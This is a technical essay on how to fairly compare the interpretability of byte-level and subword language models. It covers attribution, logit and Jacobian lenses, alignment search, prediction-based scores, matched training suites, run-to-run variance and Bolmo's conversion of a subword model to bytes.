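Suppose a byte model and a subword model read the baker sentence and answer whether food woke the speaker. Both give the right answer a probability of 0.90 with the full sentence, 0.30 without "bread", and 0.80 with "brea", because the word is still readable. Both attributions correctly rank "bread" first. Deleting the highest-ranked unit removes the whole word for the subword model, which lowers the probability by 0.60, but only one letter for the byte model, which lowers it by about 0.10. The subword attribution therefore looks six times as faithful, even though the two are equally good.

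Deleting the top 5% of units instead would remove one token from the subword model's input or four bytes from the byte model's. The byte model would be left with a two-byte fragment of " bread", which could disturb it in ways that a missing word would not. Deleting the same letter from both texts could disturb the subword model more, because the tokenizer might split "brea" into "b" and "rea". The subword model would then lose a letter and also get two unfamiliar tokens.

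The best solution is to treat words as the units from the start. The researcher computes the attribution over whole words, deletes whole words from the text, and then splits the edited text into each model's own units. In these examples, "us" and "bread" each get 1/2 in both models, and deleting "bread" lowers the probability by 0.60 in both.

That satisfies the text and regrouping requirements, but not the baseline requirement. Removing a word also slightly changes the output of an untrained network, and a good attribution method could predict those changes accurately, so a network that has learned nothing could have very faithful attributions. Attributions also concern only the input, so they can't show whether the network's intermediate states are readable.

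### Reading states through the output vocabulary

A language model's last step is to multiply its final state by the unembedding matrix, which gives a score for every entry in its vocabulary. The logit lens applies this step to a state from an earlier layer. At " warm" in the baker sentence, a middle layer of a subword model might already rank " bread" first, which anyone can understand. *The Latin Substrate*, a 2026 study of how models choose between writing systems, notes that such readouts can be poorly calibrated in early layers, because the model was not trained to apply the output step to those states, and it uses only the last ten layers.

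Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, correct for the difference between layers with a method they call the Jacobian lens. They measure how a small change to a state in one layer affects the final-layer states at the same position and at all later positions. They average these effects over positions and over 1,000 prompts to get a matrix J for that layer. For a state h and unembedding matrix W, the readout is

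> softmax(W × norm(J × h)),

where norm is the model's usual rescaling and softmax turns scores into probabilities. Leaving out J gives the logit lens.

Gurnee and colleagues applied the method to Anthropic's Claude models. In one test, Claude Sonnet 4.5 had to copy an unrelated sentence while working out 3² − 2. The readouts at one word of the copied sentence changed from "arithmetic" in earlier layers to "nine" and then "seven" in later layers. Readouts were mostly uninterpretable in roughly the first third of the layers.

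These readouts are words because the model's vocabulary contains words. A byte model's output layer covers only 256 byte values. At the space after "warm", its readout can show at most "b", which could be the start of "butter" or "bacon". Nearly every readout in a byte model would be ambiguous in this way. Subword models sometimes have a milder form of this problem. *Do Llamas Work in English?* (2024), which used the logit lens to see which language a model's middle layers favour, discarded words that shared a token prefix with their English translations.

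The Jacobian lens would also lose the order of the letters. It averages the effects on all later positions, so a state that makes a byte model likely to write "bread" should raise the scores of the same five letters as a state that makes it likely to write "beard".

It would also miss much of the state. The byte transformer in *Bridging the Gap for Tokenizer-Free Language Models* (2019) has 1,024 dimensions in each state, and 256 output directions can cover at most a quarter of them. A subword vocabulary usually has many more output directions than the state has dimensions.

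The chance baselines also differ greatly. Gurnee and colleagues count a concept as recovered if it is among the top-ranked entries in any layer, and they generally read 25 layers. If the rankings were random and independent, a given byte would be in the top ten of at least one layer 63% of the time, compared with 0.5% for a token from a vocabulary of 49,152.

One possible fix is to decode several bytes and multiply their probabilities. But the model can compute the probability of "r" only after it has read "b", and the same goes for every later letter. In the earlier example, the last three letters of "bread" had a total surprisal of only 0.4 bits under the byte model. Most of that certainty comes from the preceding letters, so it is weak evidence that the original state contained the whole word.

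Alternatively, the researcher can convert the subword readout into bytes. *Breaking the Token Ceiling* does this to train byte models on the predictions of subword models. One of its methods adds up the probabilities of all tokens that begin with the same byte, which gives the exact distribution for the first byte. For each later byte, the method keeps only the tokens that match the text so far and extend beyond it. In its example, the word "tiramisu", this drops the token "is" (probability 0.125) and keeps "isu" and "isk", so the later distributions are only approximate. The conversion also discards the whole-word readouts that made the subword model easy to read.

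Gurnee and colleagues offer a more promising repair, developed because many words are longer than one token even in Claude's vocabulary. They listed about 12,700 common words and had Claude write short passages that lead up to each word and stop just before it. For each word, they averaged the model's states at the ends of its passages, subtracted the average for the other words, and adjusted for directions in which the states vary widely anyway. This gives each word one vector, called a template, however many tokens it has.

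They compared this template lens with the Jacobian lens on 126 questions that require an unstated intermediate concept, such as photosynthesis. The concepts were one to four tokens long. The Jacobian lens did much worse on longer words, and averaging its scores over a word's tokens didn't help. The template lens did about equally well at every length. When a model was reading a story about blackmail, the Jacobian lens showed the fragments "black" and "ext", while the template lens showed "blackmail".

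A researcher could satisfy the text requirement by building templates for the same words in a byte model. However, the template lens sometimes shows the final answer in early layers and skips the intermediate step. When the model's next word was in the template vocabulary, that word was among the top ten readouts only 67% of the time.

As with sparse autoencoders, random vectors for whole tokens might give an untrained subword model an advantage, because passages that lead up to "bread" often mention ovens and loaves. The researcher would need to build templates for untrained copies of both models to measure any such advantage. Merging neighbouring states could also change the score, since the last state would then cover more text.

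### Matching both models to one algorithm

Researchers can also write down an algorithm for a task and test whether a network works in the same way. *Causal Abstraction* (2023) sets out the theory, whose central idea is that the network and the algorithm have the same counterfactual behaviour, meaning that they respond alike when someone changes a value partway through. The algorithm doesn't need to mention tokens or bytes, so researchers can test both models against the same one.

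Take the task of reversing a string. A simple algorithm for three letters stores them in variables V₁, V₂ and V₃ and writes them out in the opposite order. An interchange intervention tests whether a network does this:

1. Choose a base input, "abc", and a source input, "def".
2. In the algorithm, replace the value of V₃ for "abc", which is "c", with the value of V₁ for "def", which is "d". The output changes from "cba" to "dba".
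3. Decide which numbers in the network's states should correspond to each variable.
4. Run the network on "def" and save the numbers for the first letter.
5. Run it on "abc", but put the saved numbers in place of those for the third letter.
6. Check whether the network writes "dba".

Interchange intervention accuracy is the share of such tests that the network passes. The final check compares text, so the result is the same whether the network writes "dba" as one token or three bytes. *The Strawberry Problem* (Cosma, Ruseti and colleagues, 2025) also scores 19 synthetic word and letter tasks by exact match to compare models with different tokenizers.

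The choice in step 3 does depend on the unit, because a byte model has a separate state for each letter, while a subword model may have to keep all three letters in one state. *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* (2023) points out that a network implements an algorithm only relative to a particular alignment between them.

In *Inducing Character-level Structure in Subword-based Language Models with Type-level Interchange Intervention Training*, Huang, Wu and colleagues (2022) fixed the alignment in advance and trained a model to fit it. They used T5-Small, a subword model with 512 numbers in each state. They reserved 16 numbers for each of up to 16 characters in a token and left the other 256 for everything else. During fine-tuning, the model learned from both ordinary examples and interchange interventions like the one above,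 for which the algorithm supplied the correct output. A letter could move from any place in one string to any place in another, so the model had to represent "d" the same way wherever it occurred.

They tested six tasks. The table shows the percentage of outputs that were exactly right on some of the harder tests. "Unfamiliar" means the tokens did not appear in the fine-tuning data.

| Task | T5-Small | T5-Small with character training | ByT5-Small |
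|---|---|---|---|
| Reverse a string, familiar tokens | 49.3 | 59.7 | 99.2 |
| Reverse a string, unfamiliar tokens | 0.25 | 28.0 | 99.1 |
| Convert units, unfamiliar tokens | 65.0 | 67.7 | 84.4 |
| Unscramble a word, unfamiliar tokens | 2.9 | 72.6 | 74.7 |
| Correct one word, real spelling errors | 44.9 | 51.8 | 31.3 |
| Correct a word where the context matters | 36.6 | 46.6 | 33.7 |
| Find a hidden word, overlapping words and reworded clue | 64.1 | 64.8 | 57.5 |

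ByT5 did best on tasks that depended only on letters, and the subword model with character training did best on tasks that also depended on meaning and context. To test unfamiliar tokens, Huang and colleagues replaced each one with familiar tokens and wrote in an average vector for each of its letters. This gave the model the spelling, which the ordinary T5-Small had to infer. The jump from 2.9% to 72.6% therefore shows that the model could use the letter vectors, but not that it could spell unfamiliar tokens without them.

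All these figures measure performance. To assess interpretability, Huang and colleagues plotted the letter vectors from the reversal task. In the model with character training, vectors for the same letter lay close together, whichever token they came from. The ordinary subword model did not show this pattern at the same locations, though it could have kept information about letters elsewhere.

The study shows that training can give a subword model readable letter representations even though its input is not split into letters. It can't show which kind of model is easier to align, because Huang and colleagues trained this structure into the subword model and did not give ByT5 the same training.

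### Can an alignment fit anything?

To compare existing models, a researcher has to search for an alignment. Distributed alignment search, the usual method, learns a rotation of the state so that a few of the rotated coordinates behave like the algorithm's variable. One objection is that a flexible enough search will always find an alignment.

*The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) proves a strong version of this objection. If the search may use any reversible function instead of a rotation, then under fairly weak assumptions every algorithm fits every network that solves the task. One assumption is that a state retains enough information to identify the whole input. A powerful function can then recover the input and run the algorithm on it.

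They also tested this on Pythia models, on the task of choosing the right name to finish a sentence. Flexible functions reached 100% interchange intervention accuracy on models with random weights, and also aligned the algorithm with trained models of 31 million and 70 million parameters, which can't do the task. With rotations, the accuracy for the 410-million-parameter model came close to 100% only after full training. Allowing only rotations and running the same search on untrained copies therefore removes much of the problem.

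Some of it remains, however. In *Parasite Features*, Sutter, Yao and colleagues (2026) looked for a "carry the one" variable in Llama 3.1 8B. Changing this variable when the model adds 27 + 64 should change its answer from 91 to 81. Rotations alone could not produce this effect, but it appeared when they let the search also stretch and skew two of the rotated coordinates.

The search had joined two directions that the model seems to use separately, if at all. One separated sums that need a carry from sums that don't, and the other shifted the answer by ten. Joining them made the first seem to control the second. With both directions removed, the model still got 98.8% of sums right, compared with 99.1% normally and an average of 99.12% with random pairs of directions removed. The researchers note that models can compensate for missing parts, so a small drop doesn't fully prove that the directions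 were unused.

Spelling tasks could make this mistake especially likely in byte models. Near the input, a byte model's states separate letters almost perfectly, so a search for a letter variable would always have a suitable first direction and would need only a second one that changes the output. Removing the directions, as in the addition study, would help expose a false match.

Regrouping can also raise the best possible score without any change to the network. Rotating a state of *d* numbers involves *d*(*d* − 1)/2 adjustable angles. Four separate byte states of 512 numbers each have 523,264 angles in total, while one merged state of 2,048 numbers has 2,096,128, about four times as many. The joint rotation can do everything the separate ones can, so merging cannot lower the best possible score.

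The same thing happens in a real comparison whenever a variable belongs to a whole word. A joint search over "bread" covers five states in a byte model and one in a subword model. Giving both searches the same number of adjustable values is fairer, but then the byte search must leave out some of the information in its five states.

### Predicting what the model will do

A good explanation should help someone predict the model's behaviour. The researcher can give a person or a program an explanation of each model and ask which new questions that model will get wrong. The byte model and the subword model answer the same questions, so the scoring does not depend on positions.

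Plain accuracy would still be misleading. Suppose the subword model gets 30% of the questions wrong and the byte model 10%. Someone who always predicts that the model will answer correctly is right 70% of the time for the subword model and 90% for the byte model. If predictors with explanations reach 82% and 94%, accuracy rises by 12 points for the subword model and only 4 for the byte model, even though the explanations removed 40% of the wrong predictions in both cases.

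A prediction test also needs a control group, because people can learn a lot from a model's past answers alone. If both groups see the same past answers and only one sees the explanation, the difference in their accuracy measures what the explanation adds. That difference should be near zero for an untrained model that always picks the first option, since the control group would soon notice the pattern. This makes prediction the only candidate measure with a natural baseline.

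The explanation itself can still depend on the input unit. If it is a list of sparse autoencoder features, merging four byte states into one would change the features and the predictions based on them. The score also depends on the reader. A language model that reads subwords may follow an explanation about tokens more easily than one about letters, and an explanation of a byte model may take longer to read. The researcher can set a common length limit, but this could favour the model whose explanation is easier to shorten.

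Description length deals with the question of length directly. It extends the idea behind description-length probing from a probe's labels to the behaviour of the whole model:

> description length = (bits in the explanation + bits needed to correct its predictions) / bytes of text.

A long explanation that predicts everything and a short one that predicts little can both score badly. The number of bits needed to correct an explanation's predictions doesn't depend on how the text is grouped into units, because losses add up across units.

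The baseline depends on what the explanation has to predict. If it has to predict text that the model generates, untrained character-level and subword models have different baselines, as they do on bits per byte.

When the task is to predict which of four listed answers a model chooses, each question carries at most 2 bits for both the character-level and the subword model. A test of 1,000 questions therefore carries at most 2,000 bits, or 250 bytes. An explanation longer than that would add more to the description length than it could save, so a realistic test would need far more questions. An untrained model could also score extremely well if it always picks the first option, because one short sentence describes it completely. A low description length may therefore mean that a model is easy to understand, or only that it does very little.

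None of the candidates meets all three requirements, though some of the failures are easier to repair than others:

| Candidate | Requirement it fails | What helps |
|---|---|---|
| Attributions added up within words | Baseline and regrouping | Treating words as the units throughout repairs regrouping |
| Logit lens and Jacobian lens | All three | Word templates repair the text requirement |
| Alignment with an algorithm | Baseline and regrouping | Rotations only, equal search sizes, untrained copies |
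| Predicting errors | Regrouping, through the explanation | An explanation method that works on whole words |
| Description length | Baseline | Reporting untrained models and capability alongside it |

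## What can be learned from training matched models from scratch?

No measure can correct for differences in depth or training text between models such as mT5 and ByT5. Researchers can remove these differences only by training the models themselves, as several groups have done. Those groups measured prediction and task performance, not interpretability, but other researchers could apply interpretability methods to their models or reuse their training recipes.

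### Fourteen models with different tokenizers

The most direct design is to train the same network several times, changing only the tokenizer. *TokSuite* (Altıntaş, Ehghaghi and colleagues, 2026) did this with 14 existing tokenizers. Each model follows the design of Meta's Llama 3.2 1B and has about one billion parameters in its layers. Each was trained for 100,000 steps on web text in English, Chinese, Turkish, Italian and Farsi.

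One of the 14 models takes bytes as input. The paper calls it "ByT5" because it uses ByT5's 259-entry tokenizer, but it is a new model with Llama's architecture.

The random weights a model starts from can affect its results. To give all 14 models the same start, Altıntaş and colleagues merged the vocabularies into one "super vocabulary", in which each distinct string of bytes has one entry. They drew one random vector for each entry and one set of random layers. Every model copied the layers and took the vectors for its own entries, so two models whose tokenizers contain " bread" start with the same vector for it. The byte model shares only single-byte entries with the others, but its layers start out identical to theirs. This shared start would be useful for random baselines, because any difference between two untrained models' scores would have to come from the tokenizer and its vectors.

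The models did not read the same amount of text. Each processed about 105 billion positions, but that covered 100 gigabytes of text for the byte model, 452 for the model with Llama 3.2's tokenizer and 477 for the model that read the most. Of the budgets compared earlier, this is the one that matches layers and compute but gives the byte model less than a quarter of the text that the model with Llama's tokenizer read. The vocabulary tables also differ in size. If the states have 2,048 numbers, as in Llama 3.2 1B, the input and output tables together have about 525 million parameters with Llama's tokenizer and about one million with bytes.

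Altıntaş and colleagues argue that training the models on the same text would be worse, because they would then train for different numbers of steps. As a check, they retrained four of the subword models on the same text, and the results on their main test hardly changed. They did not retrain the byte model, which would need about 450,000 steps to cover as much text as the Llama-tokenizer model. Their runs took three to five days on eight GPUs, so this one would take about two weeks or more.

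They also report that all the models reached similar bits per byte (BPB), which would suggest equal capability, but the measure they describe is a different quantity, the loss divided by log₂ of the vocabulary size. By that measure, a byte model at 1 BPB scores 1 / 8.0 = 0.125. A subword model at 1 BPB, with 4.5 bytes per token and Llama's vocabulary, scores 4.5 / 17.0 = 0.265. Models with similar curves on this scale could therefore differ greatly in BPB.

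Task scores suggest a modest gap between the byte model and the Llama-tokenizer model. On the suite's own simple questions, they averaged 80% and 87%, respectively. *No Single Tokenizer Feature Reliably Predicts Downstream Language Model Performance* (2026) tested the same models independently. The byte model scored 78.2% and the Llama-tokenizer model 79.8% on an English analogy test. On BBH, a set of difficult reasoning tasks, they scored 20.9% and 23.7%.

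All 14 models are public, along with the training code and a reconstruction of each model's training text. A researcher could already train sparse autoencoders on the byte model and the Llama-tokenizer model, and could limit the data to text that both were trained on. Maliyawala and Lisal's twins are also public and more closely matched in text, but their byte model merges bytes into patches, which the byte model in this suite does not do.

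### Matching the text instead

Meister (2026), in *TokEval*, trained every model on the same documents in the same order. The main experiments compare 46 tokenizer configurations, and these models produced the weak correlations between BPB and task scores described earlier. Schaeffer and Koyejo note that the public release contains 231 models. In the group they analysed, total parameter counts range from 0.98 to 1.60 billion because vocabulary sizes differ. The same documents become between 9.0 and 10.5 billion tokens, so the number of training steps varies by up to 17%.

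None of the models in the main experiments takes individual bytes as input. Meister says that most of the tokenizers use "byte-level encoding", but this means that BPE starts with bytes and merges them into subwords. A model that took individual bytes would not match the others, because it would need four to five times as many steps to process the same documents.

The results also show how hard it is to change just one thing about a tokenizer. Models whose tokenizers split the names in computer code into more pieces also tended to predict ordinary text worse, with a rank correlation of 0.53. Among the 19 tokenizers that used plain BPE, the correlation was −0.03. Meister suggests that the tokenizer's algorithm affects both how names are split and how well the model predicts text. Switching from subwords to bytes changes even more at once, including vocabulary size, sequence length and the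 places where words split. Researchers can use a suite to estimate the total effect of that switch, but not to determine which of these changes caused it.

### Changing the unit in small steps

Limisiewicz and colleagues varied the size of the unit within one architecture. They trained 988 versions of the Byte Latent Transformer, with patches that averaged 1, 2, 4, 6, 8 or 12 bytes. For each patch size they trained models of many sizes, at budgets from 5 × 10¹⁸ to 2 × 10²¹ FLOPs. They then fitted the best amount of training text, B, as

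> B = B₀ × C^α × T^β,

where C is the compute budget and T is the number of bytes per patch. Longer patches save compute, and β shows how best to spend the savings. If β is 0.5, half of the savings (on a logarithmic scale) should go to more text and half to a larger model. The fitted value was 0.479. Patches four times as long therefore call for 4^0.479 ≈ 1.9 times as much text and about 2.1 times as many parameters, so the ratio of bytes to parameters hardly changes. This is the main scaling result, and it explains why the best ratio stays near 60 bytes per parameter at every patch size.

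The result implies that, when each model has the best size for the same compute budget, a model with one byte per patch has about half the parameters and half the training text of a model with four. Two models in an interpretability study can therefore both be compute-optimal and still differ in width and in how many rare names appeared in their training text.

The best patch size was about 3.7 bytes at 10²⁰ FLOPs and 3.3 at 2 × 10²¹, and both shorter and longer patches raised the loss. Comparing only two sizes could therefore easily mislead. Researchers who compared 1 and 4 bytes would conclude that longer units help prediction, but if they compared 4 and 12, they would conclude the opposite.

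An interpretability score could have a peak like this too, and six settings would reveal it. They would also make luck a less likely explanation. If the unit has no effect, two scores fall in the predicted order half the time, but six do so only once in 720 tries. A steady trend would be evidence against accidental differences, such as a bad learning rate in one run, because those would have to grow with patch size. But it would not rule out sequence length or compute per byte, which do change with patch size.

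Because the models come in many sizes, a researcher could control for capability by picking one model at each patch size so that all six have nearly the same BPB, then checking whether the trend in interpretability remains. One could also compare models of equal size trained on equal amounts of text and let compute vary.

Patching introduces its own confound, however, because the local encoder and decoder have to do more as patches grow. At 12 bytes per patch, the baker sentence has about seven patches, each covering two or three words, and the decoder has to spell all of them. Spelling features could move from the main layers into the decoder. A researcher who examined only the main layers would see those features disappear as patches grew, even if the whole model still had them.

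The position of the boundaries also changes. Limisiewicz and colleagues lengthen the patches by raising the level of uncertainty at which a new one starts. Longer patches therefore begin at more surprising places on average, so patch size and type of boundary vary together. Cutting the text at fixed intervals would avoid this, but would often cut words in awkward places. Even the models with one byte per patch are not flat byte models, since they keep the encoder and decoder. (The models do leave out hash embeddings, which could have covered more bytes than the patches themselves.)

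For comparison, Limisiewicz and colleagues trained 320 ordinary models without patches. The average token length was 1.01 bytes for characters, 3.71, 4.16 and 4.57 bytes for three versions of a BPE tokenizer, and 6.16 bytes for a tokenizer that can join several words. To make the two BPE versions with shorter tokens, they disabled 90% or 75% of the vocabulary but kept the full vocabulary tables, so table size can't explain a difference among the three.

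These models scaled similarly to the patch models. The best character model had a BPB of 1.268 at 10¹⁹ FLOPs, compared with 1.064 for the original BPE tokenizer. At 2 × 10²¹ FLOPs, the scores were 0.903 and 0.848. The gap narrowed from 0.204 to 0.055, in line with Lee and colleagues' finding that byte models catch up at larger budgets.

An interpretability study could use the ordinary models to check a trend found in the patch models, but none of the ordinary models has an average unit length between 1.01 and 3.71 bytes. Any difference between characters and subwords would therefore depend on the character models alone, much as it would in a single pair. Disabling even more of the vocabulary could fill this gap with models whose units average two or three bytes.

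The paper's opening page links to code but not to trained weights, so researchers may have to train their own models. They wouldn't need to train all 988. Six models at 10²⁰ FLOPs each would together take less than a third of the compute of one model at the largest budget.

### Adding one subword property at a time

Gigant and colleagues started from a flat byte model and gave it one property of subword models at a time. The model has 32 layers and 1.7 billion parameters, and they trained it on English educational web pages. The table lists the seven hypotheses they tested about why subword models predict text better.

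| What might help subword models | Change to the byte model | Effect on prediction loss |
|---|---|---|
| A larger vocabulary table | Extra input vectors for runs of up to three bytes, with 71 million parameters | Slightly lower |
| More text for the same compute | Sums of every four byte vectors for 50,000 steps, then normal training | Clearly lower, but only after the return to normal training |
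| Knowing where subwords end | A mark on the last byte of each subword | Much lower, but no gain without the marks |
| Knowing where subwords start | A mark on the first byte of each subword | Lower, with some gain even without the marks |
| Counting distance in subwords | The same position number for all bytes of a subword | Lower, but little lasting gain |
| Averaging the loss over subwords | A rescaled loss | Hardly any change |
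| Predicting whole subwords | Subword outputs for 50,000 steps, then normal training | Higher |

The boundary experiments help separate marks that teach the model about words from marks that only give hints about upcoming text. A mark on the final "d" of "bread" shows that the subword ends there, so the next byte is probably a space or a punctuation mark. The model can use this hint without learning anything about words, which explains why the gain vanished when Gigant and colleagues tested the model without marks. Marks on first bytes can also give hints about later text, contrary to what Gigant and colleagues say, because BPE uses later letters to decide where to cut. In "reopened", a mark on the "o" suggests that the letters after it form a familiar piece. But such hints can't explain the gain that remained without the marks, so first-byte marks probably did help the model learn about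 words.

The same experiments could locate the source of an interpretability difference. Most of the modified models still have one byte at each position and the same layers, so even scores that depend on the number of positions are comparable. Return to the example in which a byte model has an explanation score of 0.60 and a subword model has 0.52. Suppose the modified byte models score as follows:

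| Model | Score | Change from the plain byte model |
|---|---|---|
| Plain byte model | 0.60 | |
| With a larger vocabulary table | 0.60 | 0 |
| With more text | 0.58 | −0.02 |
| With marks where subwords start | 0.56 | −0.04 |
| Subword model | 0.52 | −0.08 |

Word boundaries would then account for half of the gap and the amount of text for a quarter. The remaining 0.02 could come from a property that nobody simulated, or from combinations of properties. Gigant and colleagues acknowledge that testing one change at a time leaves out such combinations. For example, marks at the start of subwords and shared position numbers give the model much the same information, so using both would probably help less than the sum of their separate gains.

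Some of the changes could also affect interpretability in ways that real subwords don't. Boundary marks add a signal to the input that a probe for word boundaries would find even in an untrained model, so it would be better to examine the model after it has returned to training without marks. Summing four byte vectors loses the order of the letters. With 50,000 steps of summing and 50,000 of normal training, the model also reads 2.5 times as much text as the plain byte model. If its score changed, either the extra text or the unusual first phase could be the cause.

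The source of a difference may also depend on model size, since the larger vocabulary table helped more in smaller models with 68 million parameters. The paper gives full training settings but doesn't link to trained models. Each run took about 160 GPU-hours on Nvidia's B200 chips, so an academic group could plausibly repeat several.

### Would the difference survive a second training run?

If a researcher trains one byte model and one subword model, their scores could differ because of the unit or because of chance differences between training runs, such as the random starting weights and the order of the training text. With only one model of each kind, the researcher can't estimate how much chance affects the scores.

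Altıntaş and colleagues trained the model for one tokenizer, Llama's, from three different starting points. Their main test adds typing errors, unusual characters and other variations to simple questions, and measures the drop in accuracy as a share of the accuracy on the original questions. The average drops for the three training runs were 0.24, 0.26 and 0.27. Nine of the 14 tokenizers have averages in that range.

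The byte model averaged 0.22, which Altıntaş and colleagues describe as strong. The three Llama-tokenizer runs have a standard deviation of about 0.015. If byte models vary as much, the byte model's single run is about two standard errors better than the Llama runs' mean. With so few runs to estimate the variation, a gap of that size could easily be chance. The averages of all 14 tokenizers have a standard deviation of 0.027, but this falls to about 0.018 without TokenMonster, an unusual tokenizer that did best at 0.17. Much of the variation among the other 13 models could therefore come from their starting weights.

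Significance tests across questions don't account for variation between training runs. On questions with mathematical formatting, Altıntaş and colleagues report that the byte model's fall was 0.052 smaller than that of the model with the Comma subword tokenizer (p < 0.0001). But three runs with the same Llama tokenizer had falls of 0.09, 0.13 and 0.19 on this kind of question, so new training runs could reverse the order of the byte and Comma models. The evidence that the byte model falls less is stronger for English spelling and grammar errors, where its fall was 0.04 and those of the three Llama-tokenizer runs were 0.09 to 0.12.

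These three runs kept the order of the training text fixed, so they may understate the variation. When Altıntaş and colleagues retrained four models on matched text, the order of the text changed slightly, and three of the models trained for a different number of steps. The model with Qwen 3's tokenizer trained for about 10% more steps, but its accuracy on the unaltered questions fell from 88% to 81%.

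Interpretability studies face the same problem at two levels, because a sparse autoencoder also starts from random weights. Scoring 10,000 features instead of 100 makes the average for one autoencoder more precise, but it doesn't show whether another autoencoder, or another training run of the language model, would give the same average. If scores vary between training runs with a standard deviation of σ, and a researcher trains n models of each kind, the standard error of the difference is

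> σ × √(2 / n).

With σ = 0.03, the standard error of the gap is 0.042 with one model of each kind and 0.019 with five of each. The gap of 0.08 in the example would be about two standard errors in the first case and about four in the second.

Shared starting weights may reduce the number of runs needed. A researcher could randomly draw five sets of starting weights for the layers, train a byte model and a subword model from each set, and average the five differences. If some starting weights help both kinds of model, that effect cancels when one model's result is subtracted from the other's. Pairing will help little if the two models soon diverge because they read different units. Altıntaş and colleagues used one shared start for all 14 tokenizers, so their results can't show whether pairing helps.

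Using graded patch sizes reduces noise only slightly. With σ = 0.03 and one model at each of the six sizes, a straight line fitted to the scores against the logarithm of patch size estimates the difference between 1 and 12 bytes with a standard error of about 0.036, compared with 0.042 from the two end points alone. But the scatter of the six scores around the line also gives a rough estimate of σ without repeating any run. Using five model sizes at each patch size would lower the standard error to about 0.016.

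Training every combination of properties can estimate their effects more precisely than the stepwise design, with only slightly more compute. For four of the properties that Gigant and colleagues tested (vocabulary, amount of text, start marks and position numbers), training the plain model and four modified models three times each takes 15 runs, or 2,400 GPU-hours. Training every combination once takes 16 runs, or 2,560 GPU-hours. Each property is then present in eight models and absent from eight, so with σ = 0.03 the standard error of its average effect is 0.015, compared with about 0.024 in the stepwise design. The 16 runs also show whether the properties interact.

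## Can one trained model supply both sides of the comparison?

A researcher can convert a copy of a trained subword model to bytes with limited further training. This avoids much of the cost of repeated training runs and many of the chance differences between them. Both models start from the same weights, so they begin with the same knowledge and nearly the same abilities.

*Bolmo* calls this process byteification and says it takes less than 1% of a typical pretraining budget. At the training speeds it reports, converting a seven-billion-parameter model took about 2,000 GPU-hours on Nvidia H100s.

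### How Bolmo reads and writes bytes

The Allen Institute for AI released the Bolmo models in December 2025. Their source models are two of the institute's own subword models, Olmo 3 7B and OLMo 2 1B. Bolmo keeps all of the source model's transformer layers and replaces the parts before and after them. In the baker sentence, " bread" goes through these steps:

1. Bolmo gives each byte a vector and adds the source model's vector for the longest token that ends at that byte. At the final "d", this could be the vector for " bread" itself.
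2. A local encoder with one recurrent layer brings information from earlier bytes into each byte's state.
3. A boundary predictor compares the states of neighbouring bytes and decides where each patch ends.
4. The state at the last byte of the patch enters the source model's layers, in the place where the token's vector would have gone.
5. Bolmo adds the output of those layers to the byte states, and a local decoder with four recurrent layers predicts the next byte.

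The boundary predictor looks one byte ahead because where a tokenizer splits text also depends on what comes next. After "old", a space suggests that the token has ended, while an "e" could mean that the word is "older". When Bolmo generates text, the next byte doesn't exist yet, so the decoder predicts each byte together with whether a patch ends after it.

Bolmo's developers trained it in two stages. In stage 1, they froze the source model's layers and trained only the new parts, on 9.8 billion tokens. The new parts learned to cut text where the tokenizer does, and matched it at more than 99% of bytes. They also learned to feed the frozen layers inputs that led to the same states after the fourth layer as in the source model, and to give each patch the probability that the source model gave the matching token. In stage 2, the developers trained the whole model on 39.3 billion tokens, or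 about 173 billion bytes. The learning rate for the old layers was about half that for the new parts.

### How close Bolmo stays to its source

Further training can change a model whatever units it reads, and Bolmo's training text also included 75 million tokens of spelling exercises. To separate these effects from the effect of switching to bytes, the developers trained another copy of Olmo 3 as a subword model, on the same text and for as many tokens as stage 2.

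| Average score | Olmo 3 | Olmo 3 with further training | Bolmo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Character tasks | 56.0 | 71.0 | 75.1 |
| Code | 39.5 | 37.8 | 40.7 |
| Mathematics | 55.3 | 49.8 | 48.9 |
| Multiple choice, science | 66.3 | 66.1 | 65.5 |
| Multiple choice, other subjects | 77.7 | 76.6 | 75.8 |
| Open questions and text completion | 72.4 | 71.7 | 70.9 |

Bolmo scores 19.1 points higher than its source model on character tasks, but a subword copy of the source gained 15.0 points when trained on the same text. Only the remaining 4.1 points could come from the conversion to bytes. Similarly, Bolmo lost 6.4 points in mathematics, and the subword copy lost 5.5.

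An interpretability study should also include the middle column, the subword copy that received the extra training. If researchers compared Bolmo only with the original Olmo 3, they could attribute to bytes a change that came from the extra training. The subword copy is still an imperfect control because it kept its original input and output parts. For a closer control, researchers could replace Olmo's token vectors with new ones, train those to imitate the old ones, and then run stage 2 on subwords.

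### What the kept layers inherit

Bolmo's main layers were trained almost entirely on subwords. After the conversion, they still receive vectors that closely imitate token vectors, at nearly the same places in the text. At the end of stage 1, their weights are identical to the source model's, so any interpretability score for those layers should be almost the same in both models.

A tie between Olmo and Bolmo would therefore be weak evidence that the input unit makes no difference. The comparison tests a new input and output interface on a model that is already trained. The structure Bolmo inherits from Olmo is a confound because it can hide differences that would appear in a model trained on bytes from the start.

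One experiment suggests that much of this structure survives stage 2. Bolmo's developers took a version of Olmo 3 that had been trained further to follow instructions, calculated how that training had changed each weight in its transformer layers, and added the same changes to Bolmo's layers. On IFEval, a test of instruction following, Bolmo's score rose from 31.1% to 67.4%, slightly above the Olmo version's 66.9%. If stage 2 had thoroughly reorganized the layers, weight changes learned in a subword model would probably have damaged Bolmo. The experiment tested only one skill, though, and other features may have changed more.

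The token vectors in step 1 are also inherited, and a study of how models assemble words should remove them for the same reason it should remove hash embeddings. According to *Bolmo*, a larger local encoder can generally reach the same performance without them.

### Measuring how far the layers have moved

Researchers can measure inheritance directly by comparing the kept layers before and after conversion. This is easy with Bolmo because nearly every patch matches a token and the layers have the same order and width. Suppose the states in layer 16 have a CKA similarity of 0.96 between Olmo 3 and its further-trained copy, and 0.94 between Olmo 3 and Bolmo. Further training alone would then account for most of the change.

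For a more specific check, a researcher can train a sparse autoencoder on one layer of Olmo 3 and apply it, unchanged, to the same layer of Bolmo and of the subword copy. If it reconstructs both equally well, Bolmo's features in that layer are probably mostly inherited from Olmo 3. If it does much worse on Bolmo, the new interface has changed the layer's activations, and the researcher should train a new autoencoder on Bolmo to see how.

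It would also help to continue training and track how the layers change. Suppose both models have an explanation score of 0.52 at the start of stage 2. If the subword copy scores 0.53 after both 20 and 40 billion tokens, while Bolmo scores 0.55 and then 0.57, the growing gap would suggest that bytes are changing the layers and that training stopped before the change was complete. A gap that stopped growing would be harder to interpret. Bolmo's learning rate fell steadily during stage 2, so the layers might have settled only because the updates became small.

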